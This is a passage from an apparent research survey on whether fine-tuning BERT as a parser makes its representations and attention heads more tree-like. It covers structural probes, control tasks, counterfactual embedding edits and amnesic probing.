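The scores for most relations hardly changed. The exceptions are the two kinds of clause after fine-tuning on MNLI, which Htut and colleagues take as a sign that a task about meaning encourages the model to connect distant words. The evidence for clauses as subjects is thin. All the scores for that relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test set contained only 27 examples of it. If so, the best score among the 384 heads rose from 48.1 to 63.0 per cent because of four more correct links.

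No single head produced good complete trees. Even though Htut and colleagues supplied the correct root, the best trees were only slightly better than a chain linking each word to the next, and fine-tuning on either task made little difference. The structural probe finds far better trees in BERT's vectors. This means that much of the syntax in BERT doesn't show up in any single head's attention weights.

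Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, looked for nested phrases instead. His method compares the attention patterns of neighbouring words. If "old" and "dog" attend to much the same words, they probably belong to the same phrase, and if "dog" and "barked" attend to different ones, a phrase probably ends between them. An algorithm splits the sentence at the largest difference, then repeats this on each part.

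Fine-tuning on two inference tasks raised the average score of the heads in BERT's upper layers, and fine-tuning on two tasks about similarity of meaning lowered it. The lower layers changed little. The effect again depends on the task, even among tasks grouped as "semantic".

The results for the best heads are less clear. The best head's F1 was 39.47 in pretrained BERT and still below 40 after fine-tuning on any of the four tasks, while a baseline that always branches to the right scored 39.46. The pretrained score is close to the baseline partly because Luo added a bias towards right-branching trees, which suit English. With this bias, a head that showed equal differences between all neighbouring words would reproduce the baseline exactly. Scores for separate phrase types are more informative. The best head found 57 per cent of prepositional phrases before fine-tuning, 65 per cent after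 one of the inference tasks and 51 per cent after one of the similarity tasks.

### Attention heads after parser training

In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT as a biaffine parser in 18 languages, then built a tree from each of its 144 attention heads. They scored each pair of words by multiplying the attention in one direction by the attention in the other, and took the tree with the highest total score.

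They also wanted to know which of BERT's weights were responsible for any change. For every word, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with another's key to decide how much attention to pay, and then mixes the words' values in those proportions. The researchers trained several parsers, each time updating only some of these weights and freezing the rest of BERT. The table shows the best head's UUAS in five of the languages:

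| Weights updated in BERT | English | Czech | Spanish | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 47 | 53 | 50 | 41 | 42 |
| All | 71 | 78 | 77 | 45 | 38 |
| Keys | 53 | 64 | 59 | 41 | 41 |
| Queries | 66 | 74 | 73 | 42 | 42 |
| Keys and queries | 65 | 76 | 74 | 43 | 41 |
| Values | 64 | 72 | 76 | 45 | 42 |
| Feed-forward layers | 60 | 71 | 67 | 42 | 40 |
| *Chain of neighbouring words* | *36* | *40* | *40* | *40* | *41* |

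In English, Czech and Spanish, parser training improved the tree that can be read directly from a single attention head from mediocre to fairly good. This is stronger evidence of a change in BERT itself than a probe score, because reading the tree requires no learned map. It is also much broader evidence than Kondratyuk and Straka's inspection of one sentence. The improvement appeared only from layer 7 upwards, slightly above the layer where Merchant and colleagues' structural scores began to rise. In French and Chinese it was small or absent. Ravishankar and colleagues suspect that the way BERT splits Chinese text is partly responsible, but they have no good explanation for French.

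The reported gains are probably inflated. The researchers fine-tuned BERT for 20 passes over 1,000 sentences per language, then measured the trees in the table on the same sentences. Some of the improvement may come from memorizing the training trees. Held-out sentences would have given a fairer comparison.

Training the values alone worked about as well as training the keys and queries. This surprised Ravishankar and colleagues, because a head's values don't affect its own attention weights. They can affect attention in later layers, though. For example, changing the values in layer 8 changes the vectors that layer 9 uses to compute its keys and queries. A head's attention can therefore become more tree-like even if its own key and query weights stay the same. In the model with trained values, the best head was usually in the last layer, where these effects have had the most chance to build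 up.

Improving the attention trees did not improve the parser much. Ravishankar and colleagues tested their parsers on separate treebanks and found that the share of words attached to the right syntactic head was about the same whichever weights they updated, even when they froze all of BERT. The scoring layer could apparently identify the heads from the original vectors. Only the labelled score varied much, and it depended most on the feed-forward layers.

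This is hard to reconcile with Merchant and colleagues' freezing test, in which the parser got worse quickly as more layers were frozen. Part of the difference may be that their score counted labels as well as syntactic heads. Ravishankar and colleagues' test treebanks also follow slightly different conventions from their training data, which could hide some of the benefit of fine-tuning. Vilares and colleagues compared a single layer with an LSTM and found that the size of the benefit depends on the parser.

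A model does not necessarily rely on its most tree-like heads. Luo tested this by switching off heads in a BERT fine-tuned to recognise paraphrased questions. Accuracy stayed above 80 per cent when the seven worst heads for phrase structure in each layer were switched off, more than 10 points higher than when the seven best were. The best heads might be useful for reasons other than syntax, and the pattern was weaker in RoBERTa. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a more direct test, which disrupted heads that specialise in syntax and measured the effect on the model's syntactic predictions. Disrupting these heads had a significantly stronger effect than disrupting random heads on only one of two measures, apparently because the same information can reach the output by other routes.

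## Whether a higher probe score means more tree structure

Parser training raises the structural probe's score, but that score depends on the probe and the treebank as well as on BERT's vectors, so a rise has several possible explanations. Simple algebra shows that one of them, a rotation or stretching of the vectors, can't by itself account for the rise.

### Rotating and stretching the vectors

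If fine-tuning only multiplied every word's vector by the same invertible matrix *M*, so that *h′ = Mh*, a newly trained probe could undo the change by using *BM*<sup>−1</sup> in place of *B*:

*‖BM<sup>−1</sup>(h′<sub>i</sub> − h′<sub>j</sub>)‖² = ‖BM<sup>−1</sup>M(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>)‖² = ‖B(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>)‖²*

The distances stay the same, so the scores do too. The argument also works in reverse, because any probe *B′* on the new vectors gives the same distances as *B′M* on the old ones. This second step doesn't need *M* to be invertible, so a linear map that discards some directions can lower the best achievable score but never raise it. Limiting the probe to 64 dimensions makes no difference, since neither step adds rows to the probe matrix.

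The argument so far concerns the best achievable score, which a trained probe may not reach. If fine-tuning made the syntactic directions a hundred times longer, the probe for the original model would need entries a hundred times larger than the probe for the fine-tuned model, and training might stop before they grew that large. With the settings that Vigneaux and colleagues report, each training step changes an entry by about 0.001. An entry that has to grow from 0.1 to 10 would need some 10,000 steps, or 16 passes through the English Web Treebank in batches of 20 sentences, and it may never reach 10 if the learning rate drops before then.

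Limited data add to the problem because many matrices may then fit the training trees about equally well, and the scale of the vectors affects which one training finds. Discarding directions from the vectors can also help a real probe, though not an ideal one, by removing noise that it would otherwise fit. Two partial checks are to train the probe for longer on more sentences and to standardise the vectors first, as *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* does.

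An experiment with GPT-2 suggests that scale may not matter much in practice. Vigneaux and colleagues trained probes on its vectors with and without layer normalisation, which recentres each vector, divides it by its own spread, and then multiplies and shifts it by learned amounts. A probe matrix can absorb everything except the division, because the divisor differs from word to word. Even so, the best UUAS was 77.6 without normalisation and 77.4 with it. GPT-2 isn't a parser-tuned BERT, and layer normalisation is only one kind of rescaling, but the result makes scale an unlikely source of a 14-point gain like the one Kondratyuk and Straka found.

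If the probes were well trained, a higher score after fine-tuning means that fine-tuning changed the vectors in a way no single linear map could. It may have changed different words' vectors in different ways, or moved information from one word's vector to another's.

### No new information about the parse

One might conclude that the fine-tuned vectors contain more information about the parse. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give an argument that they can't. Write *S* for the sentence, *T* for its parse and *R* for BERT's vectors. The information that the vectors carry about the parse is

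*I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)*

Here *H(T)* is the uncertainty about the parse before one sees the vectors, and *H(T | R)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The argument has three steps:

1. BERT computes *R* from *S* alone, and computation can't add information about *T*. So *I(T; R)* is at most *I(T; S)*.
2. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence. So *I(T; R)* is at least *I(T; S)*.
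3. The two quantities are therefore equal.

BERT's vectors preserve the input sentence both before and after fine-tuning, so they carry equal information about its parse. The vectors of a BERT with random weights would carry just as much. This information can be present but hard to extract, just as an encrypted letter contains everything in the original even though hardly anyone can read it.

Step 2 assumes that every vector is unique. Pimentel and colleagues defend this by pointing out that two points in a continuous space have practically no chance of coinciding exactly. They set aside the fact that computers store numbers with limited precision. Fine-tuning also doesn't move vectors randomly, since it tends to pull words with the same label together. Two vectors that differ only in the last decimal place are still unique, but no realistic probe could use the difference. So although the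 theorem is sound, the information it guarantees may be useless in practice.

Their own measurements show how far practice can be from theory. They trained deep probes on multilingual BERT and on fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information as fastText's. These are some of the estimates, in bits:

| Task | Uncertainty at the start | Left with fastText | Left with BERT |
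|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Parts of speech, Basque | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Parts of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Dependency labels, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The Basque and Turkish results would be impossible with perfect probes. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data.

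They also conclude that BERT encodes at most 12 per cent more about syntax than fastText does. That figure is the English gain on dependency labels (0.55 bits) as a share of the initial uncertainty about the labels. The same gain is 55 per cent of the uncertainty that remains after using fastText. The probe also receives both words of a correct link and predicts only the label, so the task doesn't measure how well BERT's vectors reveal which words are linked.

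Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the information present. That advice would defeat the purpose of a before-and-after study, because a perfect probe would score the same on both models. There is a difference to measure only because the structural probe is so limited. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define "easier" more carefully. For the structural probe, "easier" has a fairly concrete meaning, which is that a single linear map trained on a treebank of a given size gets more of the links right.

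### Control tasks

A probe trained on parses may also learn some parsing itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They randomly assigned a rule to each word in the vocabulary and trained the probe to predict the results. For head-finding, the rule attached the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If the rule for "dog" was to attach it to the first word, its correct "head" in "The old dog barked" would be "The". No language model could have learned these rules in pretraining, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its rule.

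They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity. These are results for the first layer of ELMo on the Penn Treebank:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Head, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head, bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
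| Head, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The head-finding probe with a hidden layer did better on the random rules than on English grammar. Its score of 92.3 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how much syntax is in ELMo.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity rewards probes that memorise badly, although much of knowing a language is memorising words. They prefer to keep the real labels and replace the vectors with simpler ones, as in their comparison with fastText. The choice may not matter much, because *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows, in theory and by experiment, that changing the labels and changing the vectors are equivalent controls if the change is random.

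Hewitt and Liang didn't test BERT or the structural probe, and their head-finding control doesn't produce trees, so a structural probe would have no tree distances to fit. However, the structural probe scores very low on ELMo's context-free word vectors, which suggests that it can't recover parses by memorisation alone.

Their comparison of layers is more relevant to a before-and-after study. A linear tagging probe scored almost the same on ELMo's second layer (96.6) as on an untrained layer with random weights (96.3), but on the control task it scored 65.2 on ELMo's layer and 75.7 on the untrained one. The untrained layer made it much easier to tell words apart, and the probe could use that to guess the part of speech. Fine-tuning might also change how easily a probe can recognise words. If BERT's control score rose along with its tree score, better word recognition would be a plausible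 explanation for both. The gain in the tree score would be more convincing evidence of tree structure if the control score stayed flat or fell.

### Reading the same vectors with a parser's loss

The probe's training loss also affects its score. Hall Maudslay and colleagues gained 11.1 points of English UUAS by switching to a parser's loss. They used the same frozen vectors from multilingual BERT's last layer, so the gain did not come from a change in the model.

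Their gain is close to the 14.19 points that Kondratyuk and Straka gained by fine-tuning the same model. Kondratyuk and Straka used the distance loss both before and after fine-tuning, so the loss can't have caused the difference directly. But the size of the gain may depend on it. If switching to a parser's loss raised the unmodified model's score by 11 points and didn't change the fine-tuned model's score, only about 3 points of the gain would remain. In that case, fine-tuning would mostly have put the tree into a form that suits the distance loss. Probing both models with both losses would settle this.

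Hall Maudslay and colleagues also explain why the distance loss gave the higher Spearman correlations. A parser only has to mark each pair of words as "near" or "far". In "The old dog barked loudly", "The" is one link from "dog", two from "old" and "barked", and three from "loudly". A probe that puts linked words at distance 1 and all other pairs at distance 2 recovers the tree perfectly, but it places "loudly" as close to "The" as "old" and "barked" are, which lowers the correlation.

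To test this, they built a tree from each probe's distances and then counted the links between words in that tree. With these counts as the distances, the average difference in correlation between the two losses shrank to 0.0006. The distance loss had produced better-graded distances but not better trees. A before-and-after study could use the same step to check whether a change in correlation reflects the tree itself or just the spacing between words.

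Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer UUAS, and they see no basic difference between a probe and a small parser. One of their reviewers objected that a parser's loss assumes the answer is a tree, so it can't be used to test whether the model arrived at trees by itself. They replied that a probe with the distance loss is also trained on trees, in the form of a table of distances. That reply is fair if the question is whether trees can be extracted from the representations. For the stronger claim that the geometry itself is tree-like, extracting a tree isn't enough. The graded distances also matter, because a vector space in which everything is either near or far is a poor copy of a tree.

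### Nonsense words

Meaning can also help a probe. In "The old dog barked", one can guess that "dog" goes with "barked" without knowing any grammar, because dogs bark. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), by Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, tests probes without such clues. It replaces words at random in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank with invented ones of the same grammatical type, keeping the original parse. Our sentence might become "The old plimp dracked". The word order, the article and the ending "-ed" still show how it fits together.

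Diego-Simón and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that good probe scores may not carry over to nonsense sentences. This suggests that ordinary scores overstate how much pure syntax a probe has found. The probe isn't necessarily at fault, because BERT's own analysis of the sentence may be worse when it has never seen a word like "plimp" and has to assemble it from word pieces.

Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how predictable each word was in its context and found that this had little effect on whether the probe recovered the word's links. They infer that probes should work better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested links. But an unexpected real word still has a meaning and a familiar spelling, so testing a probe on such words isn't quite the same as testing it on nonsense.

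Parser training can teach BERT more about which words go together, because the treebank contains thousands of verbs with their subjects and objects. If a parser-tuned BERT gained 14 points on ordinary sentences but hardly any on the nonsense versions, it would mostly have learned which words go together.

### Nearby words and deep structures

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of two larger language models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They then tested the probes on 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one property at a time.

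To vary distance, they put adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The cat quickly and silently walks". A distance of three words was enough to cut accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. To vary depth, they nested clauses inside one another:

- The cat that the fox chases moves.
- The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves.

In each sentence the innermost subject and verb ("fox chases", "fox protects") are adjacent, yet the probe found that link less often as the nesting got deeper. Real sentences from the English Web Treebank showed both effects. For words ten levels down in the tree, the trained probe did no better than raw distances between the vectors.

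Even one prepositional phrase could make the probe get the tree wrong. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". It did worse when the two nouns agreed in number, presumably because either could then be the subject. The problem was milder in BERT-large, which uses the words on both sides.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. The training data are strongly skewed towards links between neighbouring words, which may bias the probe towards such links. The models may encode syntax in a way that no linear map can fully recover, or may get some sentences wrong. Only the first is a flaw in the probe's training, and the experiments don't distinguish between these causes.

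Vigneaux and colleagues looked for properties that predict how well the probe recovers each of 42 grammatical relations in the Penn Treebank. One was the distance between the two words. Another was the variety of words that can serve as the head, which they measured with a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

*H = −Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> Z<sub>xy</sub> p(y)*

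Here *p(x)* is how often word *x* is the head, and *Z<sub>xy</sub>* is the similarity of words *x* and *y*, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (interchangeable). If a relation has two equally common heads, the entropy is 1 bit when their similarity is 0, 0.42 bits when it is 0.5, and 0 bits when it is 1.

For BERT-base, head entropy, distance and the spread of distances accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in probe score between relations. Each extra bit of head entropy went with a score about 8 points lower. Doubling the typical distance went with a drop of about 17 points, if the regression uses natural logarithms. The same pattern appeared in four other models, but not in one pretrained on shuffled sentences. The pattern doesn't hold for every relation. For example, the score for the type of relation that links "think" to "needs" in "I think he needs cookies" barely changes with distance.

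In an ideal tree geometry, every link has the same length, whichever words it joins and however far apart they are. The regression gives a rough measure of how far BERT falls short of that ideal. If it were run before and after parser training, and distance and vocabulary mattered less afterwards, BERT would have moved towards a more abstract tree. The comparison would need care, because these effects must shrink as scores approach 100 per cent, whatever the reason for the improvement.

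Overall UUAS is only weak evidence of where the gain occurs. On the English Web Treebank, a chain linking each word to the next scores 41.5, so 41.5 per cent of links join neighbours. The probe on unmodified BERT would have had to miss at least a third of those links for all of Kondratyuk and Straka's gain to come from them, which is unlikely for a probe that favours neighbours. Some of the gain probably came from longer links, but we can't tell how much from overall UUAS.

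### The treebank's conventions

Some of what a parser learns is the annotators' conventions. Universal Dependencies (UD) has a sister scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which places words like prepositions and auxiliaries higher in the tree. In "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", UD links "flight" to "Denver", while SUD links "flight" to "through". The other five links are the same if we ignore direction. A perfect UD parse would therefore score 83 per cent against the SUD tree, even though it makes no mistake about English.

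Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, probed pretrained multilingual BERT with both schemes in 13 languages. They combined the distance and depth probes to get directed trees, and measured the share of words attached to the right head. At layer 7, the UD probe scored 3 points higher on average. It led by more than 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but the other probe scored slightly higher in Basque and Turkish.

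UD's higher probe scores may reflect the probe's limits as much as the grammar BERT has learned. SUD trees are taller, and UD's lead tended to be larger in languages where the height difference was larger (correlation 0.82). The average height is 4.4 levels under UD and 8.2 under SUD in Japanese, but 3.0 and 3.4 in Turkish. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes perform poorly on deep structures, which would put SUD at a disadvantage.

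Kulmizev and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT as a parser on each scheme, using the UDify design. The parsers attached 89.9 per cent of words correctly under UD and 89.6 per cent under SUD, so BERT can learn either convention, regardless of which one the probe recovers better before fine-tuning. They probed only the pretrained model, so a useful next step would be to probe both kinds of parser with both kinds of tree. If each parser gained only on its own scheme, fine-tuning would mostly be teaching conventions, whereas gains on both would mean it was teaching something the schemes share. The closest existing evidence is Pérez-Mayos and colleagues' web-text parser, which also improved on newspaper text annotated under a different scheme.

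Conventions can also hide distinctions that a model does make. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* compares questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In UD, the person eating is one link from the verb in all three questions. A probe trained on UD distances nevertheless placed the pair closer together in the third question than in the first, and further apart in the second. This happened at most layers in all 13 models tested. The differences were typically 0.1 to 0.3, compared with an ordinary distance of 2 to 3.

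The extra word "to" could explain why the pair in the second question is further apart, but not why the pair in the third is closer. The paper's explanation comes from Chomsky's minimalist theory, in which the grammar builds a sentence in chunks called phases. "He" and "ate" are in the same phase, while "him" and "eat" are not. A simpler possible explanation is agreement, since only "he ate" pairs a subject form with a tensed verb. The paper offers an experiment on the model's internal vectors as evidence against the agreement explanation, but the results were mixed across models.

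Either way, UD treats some pairs as identical even though the models distinguish them. A model fine-tuned on UD might lose such a distinction and still score higher on a UD probe, because its distances would be more uniform. It might also keep the distinction, since a parser's loss doesn't require links to have equal lengths. The study doesn't show which happens, because all 13 models were only pretrained.

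### Matching explanations to controls

Parser training might also improve the score even when the trees are wrong. For instance, learning to pick a head for every word might strengthen connections between nearby words and so help the probe. To test this, one could give each training sentence the tree of another sentence of the same length, fine-tune BERT on these mismatched trees, and then probe it with the correct ones. The model could still learn that most links are short, but not which words to link. Gauthier and Levy's experiment was different because it scrambled the words of the text and used no trees in fine-tuning.

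The last column of the table covers five studies of BERT trained as a parser: Kondratyuk and Straka, Merchant et al., Pérez-Mayos et al., Vilares et al., and *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*.

| Possible reason for a higher score | Control | Result for parser-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Chance differences between runs | Repeat with several random seeds | The gain held up over five seeds (Pérez-Mayos and colleagues) |
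| Further training of any kind | Fine-tune on another task with the same sentences | The score fell after tagging (Pérez-Mayos and colleagues) |
| The treebank's conventions | Probe on a treebank with another scheme | The score still rose (Pérez-Mayos and colleagues) |
| A form that suits the distance loss | Use a parser's loss, or read trees without a probe | Trees from attention weights improved in most languages (*Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure*); no test with a parser's loss |
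| Information moved between words | Give the pretrained model a probe that reads several words | An LSTM closed most of the gap, but may have learned to parse by itself (Vilares and colleagues) |
| Training on trees, even wrong ones | Fine-tune on scrambled trees | Not tested in these studies |
| Enlarged directions that a probe finds sooner | Standardise the vectors and train the probe for longer | Not tested in these studies |
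| Easier recognition of words | Run a control task before and after | Not tested in these studies |
| Associations between particular words | Probe on nonsense words | Not tested in these studies |
| Gains on short or shallow links only | Score links by length and depth | Not tested in these studies |

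## Experiments that edit the representations

Even if the gain from parser training held up in all these checks, it would show only that BERT's vectors contain a clearer tree. BERT might still make its predictions without using that tree.

### Why a tree can go unused

As Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies, vectors that preserve a sentence also preserve information about its tree, whether or not the model uses it. Each layer of BERT adds to the vectors it receives instead of replacing them, so information that was useful in layer 5 can still be present in layer 12, where it may no longer have any effect.

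To define "use" more precisely, split the model at some layer. The lower part turns the sentence into vectors *z*, and the upper part, *M*, turns *z* into an output. Suppose a probe reads part of the tree from a direction *u* in the vector space. The upper layers ignore that direction if

*M(z + tu) = M(z)* for every number *t*.

In that case the probe could score 100 per cent even though erasing everything along *u* would not change the output. An intervention can detect this because it replaces *z* with an edited version *z′* and compares *M(z′)* with *M(z)*.

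An edit shows that the model uses the tree only if it pushes the output in the direction that grammar predicts, or has more effect than a random edit of similar size. Random damage to the vectors would also change the output.

### Editing an ambiguous sentence

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, worked with sentences that have two valid parses. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", BERT has to fill the blank. With "were", the woman saw both of them falling. With "was", she saw the boy, and a new clause begins at "the dog". These are the two dependency trees, leaving out "the" and "and":

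```
saw                      saw
├── woman                ├── woman
└── falling              ├── boy
    ├── boy              └── falling
    │   └── dog              ├── dog
    └── were                 └── was
```

"Boy" and "dog" are one link apart in the "were" tree and three links apart in the "was" tree. The experiment tests whether changing the distances in BERT's vectors changes the word it predicts:

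1. Train a probe on the vectors from one layer of BERT-large, then freeze it.
2. Run the ambiguous sentence up to that layer and copy its vectors, so that *z′ = z*.
3. Compute the probe's loss *L*, which measures how far its output for *z′* is from the "were" tree.
4. Change the vectors slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat until 5,000 steps in a row bring no improvement.
5. Pass the edited vectors through the remaining layers and compare the probabilities of plural words such as "were" with those of singular words such as "was".
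6. Start again from the original vectors and do the same with the "was" tree.

In its simplest form, the update in step 4 is

*z′ ← z′ − η ∇<sub>z′</sub> L(probe(z′), tree)*,

where *η* is the step size. This is gradient descent, as in ordinary training, but BERT's weights and the probe's weights stay fixed and only the vectors change. Tucker and colleagues call the result a counterfactual embedding because it represents what the vectors would have been if the sentence had the other parse.

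They ran this on 243 sentences of the "boy and dog" type and 60 like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". In the second type, filling the blank with an adverb such as "immediately" makes "the vet" the subject of "ran", while filling it with "she" makes "the vet" the object of "scratched".

The edits worked on ordinary BERT, which predicts masked words. With the best probe, editing the vectors towards the "were" tree significantly raised the probability of plural words at layers 6 to 14 and some others. At layers 4 to 21, it raised that probability more than editing towards the "was" tree did. The sentences about the vet gave similar results. Comparing two trees is a good control, because if the edits merely damaged the vectors, the choice of tree shouldn't matter.

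The most effective edits used a distance probe with three layers, though edits through the linear structural probe also tended to shift predictions in the right direction. Edits through depth probes had no consistent effect, so Tucker and colleagues concluded that BERT uses something like tree distance but not depth. The advantage of the three-layer probe makes it harder to infer what BERT uses from before-and-after studies, because they rely on a linear probe, which seems to match what BERT uses less well than a more complex probe does.

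By contrast, the same experiment only slightly changed the answers of a BERT fine-tuned for question answering (SQuAD). One test sentence was "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", followed by "Who was desperate?" The answer should start with "The smart women" if the clause describes both groups, and with "rich men" if it describes only the men. The probes recovered trees well from this model too, and the edited vectors produced the intended trees, but the choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of tree did.

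Tucker and colleagues suggested that the question-answering model had not learned to use the syntax the probes detected, though they stressed that they couldn't prove it. If they are right, a fine-tuned model could keep an extractable tree without using it for its task.

### Redundant copies of the tree

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, reversed that finding. They argued that BERT may store the same syntactic information more than once, and that an edit can miss the copy the model uses.

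Suppose two numbers in a vector both record the parse, each being 1 for the "were" tree and −1 for the "was" tree. BERT's upper layers use only number A. A probe can predict the parse perfectly from A, from B or from any weighted average of the two, and nothing in its training favours A. If it happens to rely on B, gradient descent changes only B:

| | Number A | Number B | Probe's parse | Upper layers' parse |
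|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 1 | 1 | "were" | "were" |
| Edited through a probe that reads only B | 1 | −1 | "was" | "were" |
| Edited through a probe that averages A and B | −1 | −1 | "was" | "was" |

After the first edit, BERT's output stays the same even though BERT does use the parse. The fault lies with the probe.

To check whether BERT has such redundancy, Tucker and colleagues cut each 768-number vector in half and used a neural network to estimate how much information each half carried about a word's depth in the tree. For ordinary BERT at layer 4, the first half carried 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the second 2.6, and the whole vector 2.7. If the halves had contained different information, the whole would have carried about 4.8. A BERT fine-tuned for question answering showed more overlap, with 2.7 and 2.8 nats in the halves and 2.8 in the whole.

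To address this, they added dropout to the probe. During training, dropout sets a random share of the input numbers to zero, choosing different ones for each batch. A probe that relied only on B would fail whenever B was missing, so the probe would do better by spreading its weights over every number that carries the information. After training, they turned dropout off and used the probe to edit the vectors as before.

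Edits made with these probes affected the question-answering model. On prompts like "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", edits at layer 2 shifted the model's probabilities by at most 2 per cent with an ordinary distance probe, and by about 20 per cent with one trained with half of its inputs dropped. The effects were smaller for relative clauses and for sentences like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", so the model may rely on syntax less in those cases. Depth probes trained with dropout also worked in ordinary BERT, which undercuts the earlier conclusion that BERT uses distance but not depth.

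Apart from dropout, the 2022 experiments differed in using BERT-base instead of BERT-large, a newer version of SQuAD, different test prompts and up to 100 passes of probe training instead of 30. Even without dropout, the distance probe now had a small effect on the question-answering model, and this effect shrank when the probe trained for only 30 passes. But the comparison between probes with and without dropout used the same model and prompts, so it shows that dropout itself matters.

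Dropout also made the probes worse at recovering parse trees, so the probe with the best parsing score was not the best at finding what the model uses. A before-and-after study that chose its probe by UUAS alone could likewise pick one that is worse at finding what the model uses.

### Giving the model the correct tree

If the question-answering model uses syntax, editing its vectors towards the correct parse tree should improve its answers. Tucker and colleagues tested this by editing the vectors at layer 4 for 288 difficult prompts, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The answer is the cabinet, but changing "was" to "were" would make the answer the keys.

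The edits improved the answers, usually more when the probe used higher dropout. However, probes with the most dropout gave worse results when the researchers made the largest edits, perhaps because the vectors no longer resembled any that BERT normally produces. On the small validation set used to choose the layer, layer-4 edits through an ordinary distance probe gave F1 scores of 71.9 to 73.4. The best score with dropout was 75.8, though one dropout setting scored only 67.2.

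This is good evidence that the tree information affects the model's answers. It doesn't show that the model would have found the right tree by itself, because the researchers supplied it. The correct tree also nearly determines the answer, since it links "green" to the right noun.

The same method showed no effect in two models fine-tuned for inference between sentences, one trained on MNLI alone and the other on both MNLI and HANS, a set of examples that a model can't solve by relying on word overlap. Given "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" and "The keys are green", both models always answered that the second sentence follows. No edit shifted their probabilities by more than 1 per cent.

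A second test used 486 HANS prompts. In one, the task is to determine whether "The actor danced" follows from "The doctor near the actor danced". The MNLI model always predicted "yes" and scored 50 per cent, and editing its vectors towards the correct tree didn't help, which suggests that it wasn't using syntax. The model trained on HANS already scored 99 per cent, so the correct tree could hardly improve its score. A better test would have been to edit its vectors towards a wrong tree and see whether its score fell.

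The history of the question-answering result is a reason to be cautious about the inference models too. A null result means only that edits through a particular probe, at particular layers and on particular sentences, didn't change the output. Dropout makes it less likely that the probe missed the relevant copy of the tree, but doesn't rule it out.

Redundancy may also explain why disrupting attention heads had only a limited effect in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, which tested four heads in GPT-2 that link verbs to their subjects. In sentences like "The woman by the window is", the experimenters forced these heads to attend only to "window". They then compared the probabilities of a word that suits the woman ("amused") and one that suits the window ("dusty"). On a scale from 0 (the model treats "window" as the subject) to 1 (it treats "woman" as the subject), the average fell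 from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly favoured "woman".

### Removing dependency labels

Another way to test whether BERT uses information is to delete it instead of changing it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. One property was each word's dependency label, such as "subject" or "object". This is only part of the parse, because a label describes a word's relation to its head without identifying the head.

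They used a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the labels, finds the directions that the classifier relies on, and removes them from every vector. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the new vector is

*h′ = h − (w · h) w*,

which has no component along *w*. The method then trains another classifier on what remains and repeats the process until no linear classifier does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.

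As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. If BERT uses the label information, removing it should do more damage than removing random directions.

With the original word visible in the input, BERT's last layer identifies it 94.12 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 7.05 per cent after INLP removed the dependency labels, but removing random directions also reduced it to 12.31 per cent. Both procedures left little of the vectors, which have only 768 dimensions. INLP could remove up to 41 directions per round, one for each label, and its 18 rounds removed 738 in total, though some may have overlapped.

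The experiment was uninformative when BERT had to predict a masked word, as in pretraining, because accuracy fell from 56.98 to 4.67 per cent with both kinds of removal.

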